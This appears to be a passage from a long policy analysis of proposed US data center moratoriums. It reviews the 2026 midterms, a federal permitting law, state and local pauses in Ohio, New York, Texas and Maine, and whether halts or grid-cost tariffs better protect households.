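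Newsweek instead used its own ratings of how favorable each member of Congress is to AI. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day, or 87 percent, were AI "boosters." Showing that boosters were more likely to lose would require the same figure for Republicans who won. If that figure were also about 87 percent, the rating would not help predict who lost, and Republicans in Congress do lean toward the boosters on data centers. The Senate figure is even less useful, because Newsweek describes two of five defeated senators as 60 percent, when it is 40 percent.

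The two leading Republicans behind the Ratepayer Protection Act, Husted and Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, were among the losers. Their defeat suggests that sponsoring a bill on electricity costs was not enough to save a vulnerable Republican. But it is weak evidence of whether the bill helped or hurt them, because forecasters already rated both races as toss-ups in September.

However, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, according to an analysis that Reason cites. Campaign operatives in both parties also told the New York Post before the election that the message was performing poorly. Reason suggests that Democrats had little to gain by attacking data centers because candidates in both parties had turned against them. Campaigns may also have used the issue most in difficult districts, where a Democrat would have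 done worse anyway.

The local ballot measures are the best evidence of what voters wanted, because people were voting on data centers rather than on a candidate. Reason counts 41, most of which proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and data center opponents won all but two. But measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already strong, and these dealt with local construction. Free Press Action's petition *Tell the Incoming Congress* goes well beyond this evidence when it declares that "the people have spoken" and calls for a federal moratorium.

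The midterms showed that opposing data centers was popular and defending them was risky. They did not show that the issue gave Democrats control of Congress, since Trump and his party were unpopular on many other subjects and Democrats won by wide margins.

### A press conference and a permitting law

On November 17, two weeks after the election, Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference outside the Capitol to promote the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. McGovern called on Americans "from across the political spectrum" to demand a national moratorium and accused the White House of neglecting its responsibility on AI. Chellie Pingree of Maine said data centers were driving up costs, straining the grid and polluting air and water. Two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, also called for a moratorium, the Times Republican reports.

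Two days later, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal permits for pipelines, solar farms, data centers and other projects. The House passed it on December 1 by 249 to 176, according to Groetzinger (2026), in *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls the act a major boost for the AI boom. Its passage was a defeat for the groups, whose November letter had asked Congress to reject such changes.

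The law applies to projects that need a federal permit or use federal land or money. Its biggest change concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it. Courts could previously halt a project if the study was inadequate. Under the new law, a violation of that act is no longer grounds for stopping a project, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill* (2026).

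The law will probably have little direct effect on a typical data center on private land, which needs few federal permits. It could affect data centers on federal land more, along with the pipelines and power lines that supply data centers. Developers have already filed 35 applications to build on public land, according to Symons. Two Oregon Democrats, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, proposed an amendment to prevent this, but the bill's four sponsors blocked all amendments.

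CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) describes unions and the clean energy industry on one side, and environmental and tribal groups on the other. These sides did not match neatly with support for and opposition to data centers. Some climate groups wanted the law because wind and solar farms also wait years for permits. The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) presents the law as a way to lower electricity costs. The law could do that if it adds power plants and power lines faster than it adds demand, but Trump plainly expects more demand too. The day after the Senate vote, he said, "We are going to fight very hard for the data centers."

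Forty-six House Democrats and 14 Senate Democrats voted for the law. Heinrich, who had blocked the ratepayer bill for being too weak, helped write the law. The votes suggest that many Democrats would rather change how the country builds than stop construction, though a lawmaker could support both faster permits and a moratorium.

### What the new Congress could do

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have committee leaders who are friendlier to the moratorium. Pallone would normally become chair of Energy and Commerce. McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, would normally become chair of that committee, which decides which bills reach the House floor and on what terms. The House could therefore hold hearings and vote on the moratorium if Jeffries and enough of his members agreed.

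The bill would be harder to pass in the Senate, where current rules would require 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the same barrier that stopped the Ratepayer Protection Act. Trump would almost certainly veto a moratorium, and overriding him would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Sponsors would need many Republican senators to join Hawley. Without them, a vote on the moratorium would mainly put members on record before the 2028 election.

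Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature. They could subpoena technology companies and utilities for data on electricity use and on water use on the hottest days, and for the terms of power contracts. The companies now keep much of this information private.

Congress could also use spending bills. Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land. The subcommittee could try to bar the department from spending money on processing data center applications. Trump could veto a spending bill with such a ban, but he would risk closing the agencies it funds. Even if the ban became law, it would affect only federal land.

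A law on electricity costs has a better chance. Nearly the whole House voted for the voluntary version, Trump was willing to sign it, and Hawley has cosponsored a stricter bill. The parties would still have to settle whether to require data centers to pay or only require states to consider making them pay, which divided the Senate in September.

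## What has happened where states and towns paused data centers?

State and local pauses have delayed little construction so far, mostly because they exempt projects that already have permits or apply where nobody was about to build. The one large pause that has ended, at the utility AEP Ohio, led to new rules. Nobody has shown that a pause lowered electricity bills or saved water, and most are too recent to have done either.

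These pauses are the closest evidence of what a national moratorium might do, but they are an imperfect guide because developers can build in another town or state, and most pauses exempt projects that are well advanced. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop even half-built campuses nationwide, so it would probably halt far more construction than any of the measures below.

### How many places have paused

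By July 28, 2026, at least 15 states had considered a pause and at least 100 localities had adopted one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted more than 300 local moratoriums by mid-October. The number probably didn't triple in eleven weeks, since Brookings gave a minimum and the two may have counted differently.

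State bills to restrict data centers have done much worse than local measures. In *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*, Collins (2026) described state restrictions as struggling in June while towns and councils were winning. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by early August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but governors and legislators remained doubtful. A town council needs only a handful of votes and can act on one unpopular project, while a state legislature also hears from places that want the tax revenue.

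That may be changing. In September, Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) named New Hampshire, Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma. The same month, the board of Loudoun County, in the middle of northern Virginia's data center cluster, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

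The four largest cases differ in almost every respect, including which step in the process they stop.

| | AEP Ohio | New York | Texas | Maine (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | New connections to the utility's grid | Certain state environmental permits | New connections to the state's main grid | Permits for new data centers |
| Size threshold | None for the pause; 25 MW for the tariff that followed | 50 MW | None in the order | 20 MW |
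| Length | March 2023 to July 2025 | Until a state review is complete | Until an audit is complete | Until November 2027 |
| Main exemptions | Customers with signed contracts | Applications already complete; research, education, medical and manufacturing sites | Data centers already operating | None for the project the governor wanted to protect |

### AEP Ohio

In March 2023, AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus and much of the state, stopped taking on new data centers in central Ohio because its transmission lines could not carry the load of about 30,000 MW that developers had requested.

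The pause ended in July 2025, after Ohio's utility regulator approved a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms for very big customers. A new data center above 25 MW must now pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. A developer who reserves 100 MW and draws only 60 MW pays for 85 MW.

Requests then fell to about 13,000 MW. Many of the original requests were probably speculative or duplicates, and a developer unsure whether it will build has good reason not to sign a 12-year commitment. The tariff was mostly responsible for removing those requests. The pause kept the utility from promising power on the old terms during the 28 months it took to settle the new ones.

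The pause in central Ohio did not stop growth there. Contracts that AEP Ohio had signed before the pause were due to raise data centers' demand from about 600 MW in 2024 to about 5,000 MW by 2030. A national halt that exempted projects with signed power contracts would also allow those projects to add demand.

### New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul did not want a moratorium at first. In May 2026 she told reporters, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). The legislature passed one on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). On July 14 Hochul issued a narrower pause by executive order, and she made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign.

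The stated reason for the order was the number of projects waiting. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order cites nearly 12,000 MW of requests to connect to the state's grid as of May, more than 8,000 MW of which arrived in 2025. Hochul also mentioned 30 pending applications.

Under the order, the Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside applications for discretionary permits, the kind it may refuse, from data centers of 50 MW or more. But applications the department had judged complete before July 14 can go ahead. Towns can also keep issuing their own permits, so developers can get local approval during the pause.

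New York's pause on large data center permitting runs until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide environmental study, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause is often described as lasting a year, but that is the governor's estimate, and it will last longer if the study is late.

The legislature's bill had not yet reached Hochul on December 2, when supporters rallied for her signature, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. The bill would pause certain permits for one year, and it defines a "large" data center as one of 20 MW or more. Unlike the order, it also contains permanent rules. Large data centers would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to Burns (2026), in *Behind the New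 York data center pause is legislation*. Some of the requirements could affect existing sites. Developers would also have to pay for programs in the towns that host them and explain their energy and water use at public hearings.

The order is stricter than the bill for projects already under construction. The bill exempts them, while treatment under the order depends only on the status of the permit application. The order could therefore hold up a developer who had started building but still needed a state environmental permit.

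New York has only started working on rules. On September 17, regulators published a draft list of what the study should cover, including electricity costs, water supplies, air quality, noise and public health, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). Two legislators, joined by 54 colleagues, asked for hearings around the state and more time for public comment, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026).

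In November, 24 groups including Earthjustice complained that the draft was mainly about how data centers connect to the grid and neglected most of what residents worry about (readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026)). Both descriptions can be right, because the study is part of a proceeding on grid connections and can mention water and noise without examining them closely. Earthjustice also objected that speakers at the only scheduled technical conference, on October 28, assumed fossil fuels would power the new sites until 2035 to 2040 (readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026)).

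Nearly five months into the pause, the state was still deciding what to study. The governor's estimate leaves about seven more months to settle the scope, write the study, take comments and publish a final version, which looks tight.

### Texas

Texas's pause was the more surprising one because the state had courted data centers for years. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, to audit every data center seeking a connection before any of them could move forward. Projects that don't comply are to be refused a connection.

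According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), ERCOT was considering requests for more than 474,000 MW, over five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served. Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the requests. They can't all be built, at least not this decade. If those data centers drew half the power requested for them, they would use about 1,870 TWh a year, nearly three times what Berkeley Lab expects all US data centers to use in 2030.

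The audit is partly a way to find out which requests are serious. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals, and that Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements. ERCOT also postponed "Batch Zero," a new process for studying large requests together instead of one at a time. ERCOT had been due to tell applicants on August 7 how it had classified their projects, according to DLA Piper (2026).

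In August ERCOT expected its audit to cover up to 300 projects, but by mid-September it planned to survey more than 400 data centers, according to Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*. KUT's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that many projects fall outside the order. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that the order doesn't affect sites that are already running. Because it concerns connections to the grid, it presumably can't delay a developer who generates all the power on site, most likely by burning gas.

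The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the Texas audit could delay 49,800 MW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. That is about $300,000 per megawatt, or at most a few percent of what an AI data center costs to build. The forecast dates from the first week, and some of those projects might not have gone ahead even without the audit. Policy watchers quoted by Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, worried instead that the audit would do little to curb growth.

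Abbott separately halted new permits for data centers. That part of the freeze lasted only a few months, and the state's environmental regulators were reviewing permits again by November 18 (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). ERCOT was aiming to finish the grid audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Permanent rules would come later. Troutman Pepper Locke expects the utility commission to ask for more power over the industry when the legislature meets in January 2027.

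### Maine

Maine nearly became the first state to pause new large data centers. In April 2026 its legislature voted to bar permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027, to give the state time to assess their effects. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support, a data center planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Supporters failed to override the veto, which required a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

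Mills objected to the missing exemption. The federal bill has no exemptions for individual projects either, so nearly every member of Congress from a state with a half-built data center campus could make the same objection. Adding exemptions would make the bill easier to pass, but it would then stop fewer projects.

### Groton, Seattle and Monterey Park

Some towns and cities have turned pauses into permanent limits. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. The limit is less than a quarter of a football field, which allows a small company's servers but rules out anything like an AI campus.

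In Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, the council passed three ordinances banning data centers, and in June 2026 about 90 percent of voters backed a ban. Seattle's council chose a one-year moratorium the same month, which gives it until the middle of 2027 to decide what should replace the moratorium.

Other places have needed more time than they first allowed. On November 9 the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend its pause until June 30, 2027, so that it could keep studying possible rules (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Memphis has a temporary pause and is drafting permanent rules. The AI Now Institute, which supports moratoria, recommends at least 180 days, and several counties have chosen about that length. Six months is probably enough to write a zoning rule on noise or distance from homes but not much else, given that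 AEP Ohio took 28 months to write one tariff and New York is spending months on a list of questions.

Governments do write rules during pauses, but the rules vary widely. Groton's residents got a near-total ban, while AEP Ohio's customers were protected from paying for capacity that nobody uses. In its letter, Food & Water Watch asks for "adequate regulations," which could describe either outcome.

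### How much construction the pauses delayed

The best available estimate of delays comes from SemiAnalysis, which checked projects individually. It found about 21,000 MW of planned data centers in places with a moratorium and judged that only three projects, totaling about 2,300 MW, were likely to be late. That is 11 percent of the planned capacity in those places and 6 percent of the 38,000 MW that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027.

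Most of the moratoria miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline," as Tom's Hardware summarizes the findings. A county can freeze rezoning when the developer's land already has the right zoning, or stop new applications a month after the developer filed one. A six-month pause doesn't delay a project that wasn't due to break ground for a year.

Many local and state governments are also restricting data centers before anyone proposes a project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes this as a new phase, with examples from Alaska to Florida. Such a pause delays no projects at first, but it may keep developers from applying.

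The SemiAnalysis estimate leaves out the Texas freeze on permits, which could have been the most important of all, and it can't count projects that developers never proposed because of a moratorium. The 38,000 MW figure may also be too high. Running at half of capacity, those sites would use about 166 TWh a year, roughly as much growth as Berkeley Lab expects in two years. If fewer data centers open in 2027, the same 2,300 MW would be a larger share of the total.

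The press has reported much bigger numbers. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition and sells reports on it. It counted $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025 ($18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed). Its total for 2025 was $156 billion. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

These totals cover opposition of every kind, including projects that stalled because a council refused to rezone land, neighbors sued or a developer gave up after a hostile meeting. None of these requires a moratorium. The dollar values are mostly what developers announced, and nobody knows how many of the projects would have failed anyway for lack of power, tenants or money. A delayed project may still open at full size, a few months late.

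In Arizona, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan in Goodyear and Buckeye after local authorities refused the rezoning it needed. In August 2024 it announced a revised project near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. Counting the first plan as $14 billion of blocked investment would be accurate but misleading, because much of the investment seems to have moved a few miles.

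### Did projects move elsewhere?

Developers do move when they meet resistance, but there is little evidence yet that formal pauses cause them to. The most cited example is in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI met strong opposition to its gas turbines. The AI Now Institute reports that a project moved across the state line after pushback there, and cites xAI's plan for a $20 billion data center in Mississippi. The move did not change the air people in Memphis breathe, but it put the new site outside their city council's authority. It followed opposition from residents, not a moratorium. Memphis has since adopted a pause, but it would not apply in Mississippi.

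The locations of the bans suggest that they could push more developers into rural areas. Local bans are mostly in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones, according to Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*. City bans may be pushing some developers into the countryside, but cheap land and room for power lines would draw them there anyway. To test the idea, researchers could compare applications in counties next to a moratorium with those in similar counties farther away, before and after it began, but nobody seems to have done so.

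One of the better arguments for a national halt over hundreds of local ones is that blocking a data center in one town may only send it to a poorer neighbor with weaker rules. If both are on the same grid, the first town's electricity bills may rise anyway. A national moratorium would stop developers from moving to another county or state, but they could still build in other countries, which is why the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill adds an export ban.

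### Bills and water

AEP Ohio's pause is the only large one old enough to have affected electricity prices, and it did not protect customers from the biggest increase. That increase came from a jump in capacity prices that took effect in June 2025, while the pause was still in force. Capacity prices are set in a regional auction for the PJM grid, which includes AEP Ohio, so neither the pause nor the tariff that followed could shield the utility's customers.

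New York and Texas have separate grids, so a pause there could have more effect on local prices. The effect would be slow, because existing data centers keep running and most of the projects on hold would not have opened for years. A fall in New York's electricity prices this winter would reflect the weather and the cost of gas much more than Hochul's order.

A pause on new sites also can't reduce the water that existing ones use. At best, it keeps a town's spare water capacity free for other customers. Measuring that effect would require water-use figures for the hottest days, which the Texas audit could provide. Abbott's order requires every project to report its expected annual and peak water use, its water source and its plans for cooling servers. If ERCOT and the utility commission publish the answers, this information will be available for more than 400 data centers.

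## Would a halt work better than rules that make data centers pay?

Rules that make data centers pay would probably do more than a halt to hold down household electricity bills, provided that, where power is short, the rules also require new supply or require data centers to cut their use when needed. A halt would do more to limit fossil fuel and water use while governments write the rules. Neither approach would do much for entry-level jobs.

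### The case for stopping first

A halt makes the most sense if the harm is hard to undo. Electric and water infrastructure often stays in place for around 30 years, according to the World Resources Institute, and other customers may have to pay for it if the data center that needed it shrinks or leaves. New demand also keeps old power plants open. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that in 2025 owners postponed or cancelled 60 percent of the scheduled retirements of oil, gas and coal plants in PJM.

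Rules often take effect late and exempt existing arrangements. In February 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) began examining how PJM treats data centers built beside power plants, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Institutes Show Cause Proceeding on Co-Location Issues in PJM* (2025). FERC ordered changes that December, but PJM proposed to start the new services only in June 2029, more than four years after the case opened. PJM will also let customers who generate their own power keep the old terms if they had a contract by December 18, 2025. Developers can keep building in the meantime, which a halt would prevent.

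A halt would also improve the government's bargaining position, because a company that wants to build has more reason to make concessions than one with a finished campus. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, a developer agreed to use clean energy, limit noise, and pay $10 million toward the city's economic development and another $10 million toward its climate and community goals. A national halt could give Congress similar leverage over the whole industry.

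Towns and states bargain badly when they compete with each other. Suppose two counties want the same data center, which would pay $10 million a year in taxes. If one outbids the other by offering a $9 million tax break, it keeps only $1 million. The AI Now Institute describes a broader collective action problem, since a data center approved by one town can raise bills across a utility's territory. Secrecy weakens local governments further. The World Resources Institute cites a review that found nondisclosure agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia municipalities with existing or proposed data centers.

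These are good arguments for national action, but not all of them require a halt. Congress could discourage the bidding by taxing subsidies, for example. Food & Water Watch answers that "piecemeal regulations" can't fix the problem. Its main example is data centers that supply their own power.

### The argument against "bring your own power"

Technology companies and the White House present self-supplied power as a way to protect other customers. Food & Water Watch calls this a delusion, for these reasons:

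1. A data center buys power directly from a plant, often one next door. Its supporters conclude that nobody else will pay for it.
2. Total demand has still risen. The plant could have sold that power to the grid, so the grid has to run more expensive plants, and prices rise. Even a new solar farm could have replaced an old fossil fuel plant.
3. A plant that leaves the grid usually stops paying for the infrastructure that connected it.
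4. The power lines still cost as much as before, so the remaining customers pay more each.
5. Higher prices push other large users to leave, which raises prices again. The group calls this a "death spiral."

The second step is correct for existing plants. If a nuclear plant sells 480 MW to a data center instead of to the grid, everyone else has 480 MW less, just as if the data center had plugged into the grid. In PJM, where the last capacity auction fell short of its target, that would make the shortage worse.

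But if a developer adds 480 MW from a new plant that nobody would otherwise have built, the grid loses nothing, although the developer may still bid up the price of gas and equipment. The point about the solar farm holds only if someone would have built the farm anyway.

The third step puts too much of the cost on power plants. Concentric Energy Advisors' *The Risks of Cost Shifts in Serving Large Loads* (2026) explains that customers in PJM pay for most of the transmission system according to their use at the peak, so the important question is whether the data center pays. The death spiral also requires existing customers to leave, but a new data center has never contributed to the grid.

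### What Exelon's estimate shows

Food & Water Watch cites a figure for the cost of the fourth step from Exelon, which owns six utilities in and around PJM cities such as Chicago, Philadelphia and Baltimore. Exelon estimates that exempting one 480 MW customer at a power plant from grid charges would pass $121 million a year to residential customers, or $25.57 per household.

That comes to about $252,000 per megawatt. Dividing the total by the cost per household gives 4.7 million households, roughly a fifth of those in PJM, so Exelon seems to have spread the cost over its own territory. This is reasonable because transmission rates in PJM vary by zone. Food & Water Watch doesn't give the assumptions behind the estimate. Exelon and another utility company had earlier estimated that a deal at Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant would cost up to $140 million a year, according to Utility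 Dive.

Exelon has a financial interest in the outcome because utilities earn a return on their power lines. The power producer Constellation accused its opponents of protecting a monopoly and wanting to "grow their rate base," the investment they earn that return on. But Utility Dive also reported that PJM's independent market monitor backed Exelon's proposal to charge these customers like any others.

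The estimate measures what other customers would lose if the data center connected without paying, compared with if it paid. A halt is a third case. Suppose a utility's transmission system costs $1 billion a year, and a new data center would owe $121 million of that under the normal rates. The table shows how much other customers would pay in each case.

| | If no new lines are needed | If new lines cost $50 million a year |
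|---|---|---|
| Data center pays normal rates | $879 million | $929 million |
| Data center is exempt | $1,000 million | $1,050 million |
| Construction is halted | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

Other customers do best when the data center pays. Halting it is better for them than exempting it from payment, but only if it would have needed new lines. Exelon's figure therefore supports charging data centers, as Exelon wanted, much more strongly than it supports halting them.

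FERC has since closed part of the loophole. It rejected Exelon's proposal in February 2025 because the company had exceeded its filing rights. But FERC found in *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) that PJM's rules for customers with their own generators shifted costs to others. It told PJM to require that someone buy transmission service for every data center that shares a power plant's grid connection.

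The rules still leave a gap, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). A data center that can avoid drawing power from the grid does not have to reserve any. It will pay for some services based on its total demand, such as help with restarting the grid after a blackout, but FERC found too little evidence to add a charge for staying synchronized with the grid. Atlantic City Electric (2024), an Exelon utility, had argued that a data center at a nuclear plant needs much the same support as one half a mile away. A data center can avoid the issue entirely if its power plant disconnects from PJM.

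### How much could a halt save households?

The best comparison comes from Synapse Energy Economics (2025), which modeled Illinois electricity bills from 2025 to 2040 with and without data center growth. For households served by Ameren, a utility in central and southern Illinois, the average bill was $158 a month with the growth and $146 without it.

The $12 difference is roughly the most a halt could save these households, because the model in effect removes data center growth for 15 years. Most of the expected increase would probably still happen under a halt. Ameren's average bill was $109 in 2021–2023, and in the model it rises by $37 without new data centers and by $49 with them.

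Synapse did not model a national moratorium or a case in which data centers pay all the costs they cause. Its estimate for Ameren's customers assumes that their bills rise by the same percentage as bills in the Chicago area, which is in PJM. Synapse notes that this could make the estimate too low, because Ameren's grid operator expects faster data center growth, or too high, because new power plants there face fewer delays in connecting to the grid.

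### Would the data centers go abroad?

Critics of a halt expect much of the construction to move to other countries, perhaps ones with dirtier power grids. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge makes this case in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, building continued in the region, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

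Singapore is a poor guide to the United States because it is a small city-state whose customers can easily use servers in Malaysia. Some of the investment in Malaysia would have come without Singapore's pause. The American boom is much harder to relocate. Berkeley Lab's central forecast implies that US data centers will draw about 40,000 MW more on average in 2030 than in 2026. Asterisk cites a projection that capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1,000 to 3,300 MW in five years, which is less than 6 percent of the American increase. Foreign governments could expand their plans, but they would also need power plants and power lines.

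A halt could reduce global emissions even if some projects moved to dirtier grids. Suppose a US data center would have run on gas power, which emits about 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, and any computing that moved abroad would run only on coal power, which emits about 930 grams. Emissions would fall unless more than 43 percent of the computing moved.

The concern about China is harder to answer. The Cato Institute warns that a halt could hurt American competitiveness, and Asterisk argues that the United States should not give up its narrow lead in AI over a dispute about labor and environmental rules. A short pause might do little harm, since existing data centers would keep running, but one long enough to prevent much fossil fuel use would also hold back American AI companies. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill tries to solve this with an export ban on AI chips, which might slow other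 countries but would also encourage them to develop their own. Asterisk argues that sustained export controls have already had that effect in China.

### Jobs, tax revenue and tax breaks

Construction workers would lose the most from a halt. Building a data center employs hundreds of people for a limited time, including well-paid electricians. The Cato Institute cites a study's estimate that data center construction could create 4.7 million construction and skilled trade jobs. Only about eight million people work in construction in the United States, so the estimate presumably counts each year of work as a separate job or includes jobs at suppliers.

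Few jobs remain once a data center opens. The World Resources Institute cites a review of more than 1,200 US data centers, in which even the largest had fewer than 150 permanent workers and some had as few as 25. These jobs can pay well. At Google's site in central Ohio, salaries range from about $74,000 for a technician to more than $160,000 for an operations manager.

Food & Water Watch estimates that US data centers employed as few as 23,000 people in 2024, about 0.01 percent of all jobs. That count may be too low, because many security guards, cleaners and technicians work for contractors. The group also calculates that Virginia's data centers created one permanent job for every $54 million invested from 2020 to 2025, compared with one for every $322,000 at other businesses. The $54 million figure mainly reflects the high cost of the buildings and their equipment.

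That expense makes taxes a better reason than jobs for a town to want a data center. The World Resources Institute cites a national estimate that government revenue associated with the industry rose from $66 billion in 2017 to more than $162 billion in 2023. Those totals probably include taxes paid by suppliers and their employees.

States have given up much of the revenue they could have collected from data centers. Most states that have data centers exempt them from sales tax on purchases such as servers. Food & Water Watch reports that Virginia lost $1.6 billion this way in fiscal 2025 and Georgia lost $450 million in 2024. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites a lower loss for Virginia, over $700 million in 2024, and a loss of more than $1 billion for Texas in 2025. In Illinois, a Microsoft data center received more than $38 million in exemptions and created 20 permanent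 jobs, or about $1.9 million per job.

The few states that have calculated their returns lose 52 to 70 cents on each dollar of sales tax they forgo, according to AI Now. A $100 million exemption therefore brings back $30 million to $48 million in other revenue. A halt would not recover the rest, because an unbuilt data center buys no servers to tax. The state would also lose the $30 million to $48 million, though it would save on roads and other services. These results support repealing the tax breaks, but some developers would then build in states that kept them. Either a national halt or a national limit on subsidies would prevent that.

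### Who writes the rules, and who decides?

A halt gives lawmakers time but doesn't require them to use it. Brookings argues that moratoria work only if governments spend the time collecting data, making companies more transparent, and bringing legislators, industry and residents together. It also wants protections for ratepayers to become mandatory.

Supporters can reply that companies would lobby for rules if they couldn't build without them. That pressure worked reasonably well at AEP Ohio, where one utility and one regulator had a specific tariff to settle. Congress would have to settle far more, and the companies might find it easier to lobby for repeal. FERC has written new rules without a halt, and in June 2026 it opened cases on large customers at all six regional grid operators it regulates. Those rules are slow, and they cover access to the grid and its cost but not water or pollution.

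An end date would answer part of this objection. AI Now recommends a "time-bound" national moratorium, and three Indigenous groups have asked for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands. The federal bill has no end date. Adding one would limit the damage if Congress failed to act, but companies could then wait for the pause to expire.

Cato argues that communities should decide for themselves because they know their own trade-offs best, and that some want the tax revenue. A national halt would override a town that had studied and approved a project, even if the town had plentiful water and spare grid capacity.

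That is a good reason to leave noise, land use and most water questions to local governments. It is less convincing for electricity prices and emissions, because these also affect people outside the town, who get no vote. A federal rule could make data centers pay for the harm they cause elsewhere and let each town decide the rest.

### Using buildings to govern AI

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would restrict data centers to limit computing power and thereby slow AI. Asterisk calls this a "double-bank shot" and argues that combining so many aims, from AI safety to union labor, makes progress on any of them less likely. Purser would prefer Congress to require safety evaluations of the most advanced models, protect whistleblowers and expand unemployment insurance.

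Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* opposes the moratorium from the left, calling it a "massive strategic blunder" that is likely to increase the concentration of wealth it is meant to stop. This could happen if scarcity raised the value of existing data centers, because the largest technology companies own many of them and smaller rivals would have to rent from those companies.

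These objections apply more to the bill than to the letter. Restricting construction responds fairly directly to the signers' claims about power and water, though Purser's proposals better fit the claim about entry-level jobs.

Combining aims can also win a bill more support, because people worried about AI and people worried about electricity costs may both back it. But it makes the halt harder to end, since a senator who would accept strict rules on electricity costs might reject federal approval of AI products.

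### Making data centers pay for the grid

Large-load tariffs and contracts are the most developed alternative. Exelon's Chicago utility, ComEd, uses a contract called a Transmission Security Agreement. The customer commits to a schedule for increasing its electricity use and to a certain amount of revenue for the grid, and it provides financial security. It pays the difference if its use falls short, and a termination fee from a published schedule if it leaves. FERC (2026) has approved one of these contracts.

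For example, if a data center's contract guarantees $40 million a year in transmission revenue but its power use brings in only $25 million, it owes the other $15 million. Without the contract, other customers would have to cover the shortfall.

ComEd offered these terms to 11 customers, and eight accepted, according to Energy Connects' *Chicago’s Biggest Electricity Company Inks Deals*. The eight want more than 6,500 MW in total. Bloomberg Government's *ComEd Inks Deals to Keep Data Centers From Boosting Energy Bills* (2026) reports ComEd's claim that the deals will keep other customers from paying for more than $2 billion in transmission costs over the next decade. Three customers declined, which shows the limits of a voluntary contract. Oregon, Minnesota and Missouri have instead required utilities to create separate rates for large users.

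Many contracts are much shorter than the life of the equipment. If a $300 million power line lasts 30 years and the utility recovers its cost evenly over that time, a 12-year contract covers $120 million. Other customers could owe the remaining $180 million if the data center then closed and nobody else needed the line. A termination fee could cover that amount, but only if the customer could pay it. Food & Water Watch says technology companies set up separate legal entities to borrow for data centers, as Meta did for a $27 billion project in Louisiana. A utility that signed a contract with such an entity would want a guarantee from the parent company or a large deposit.

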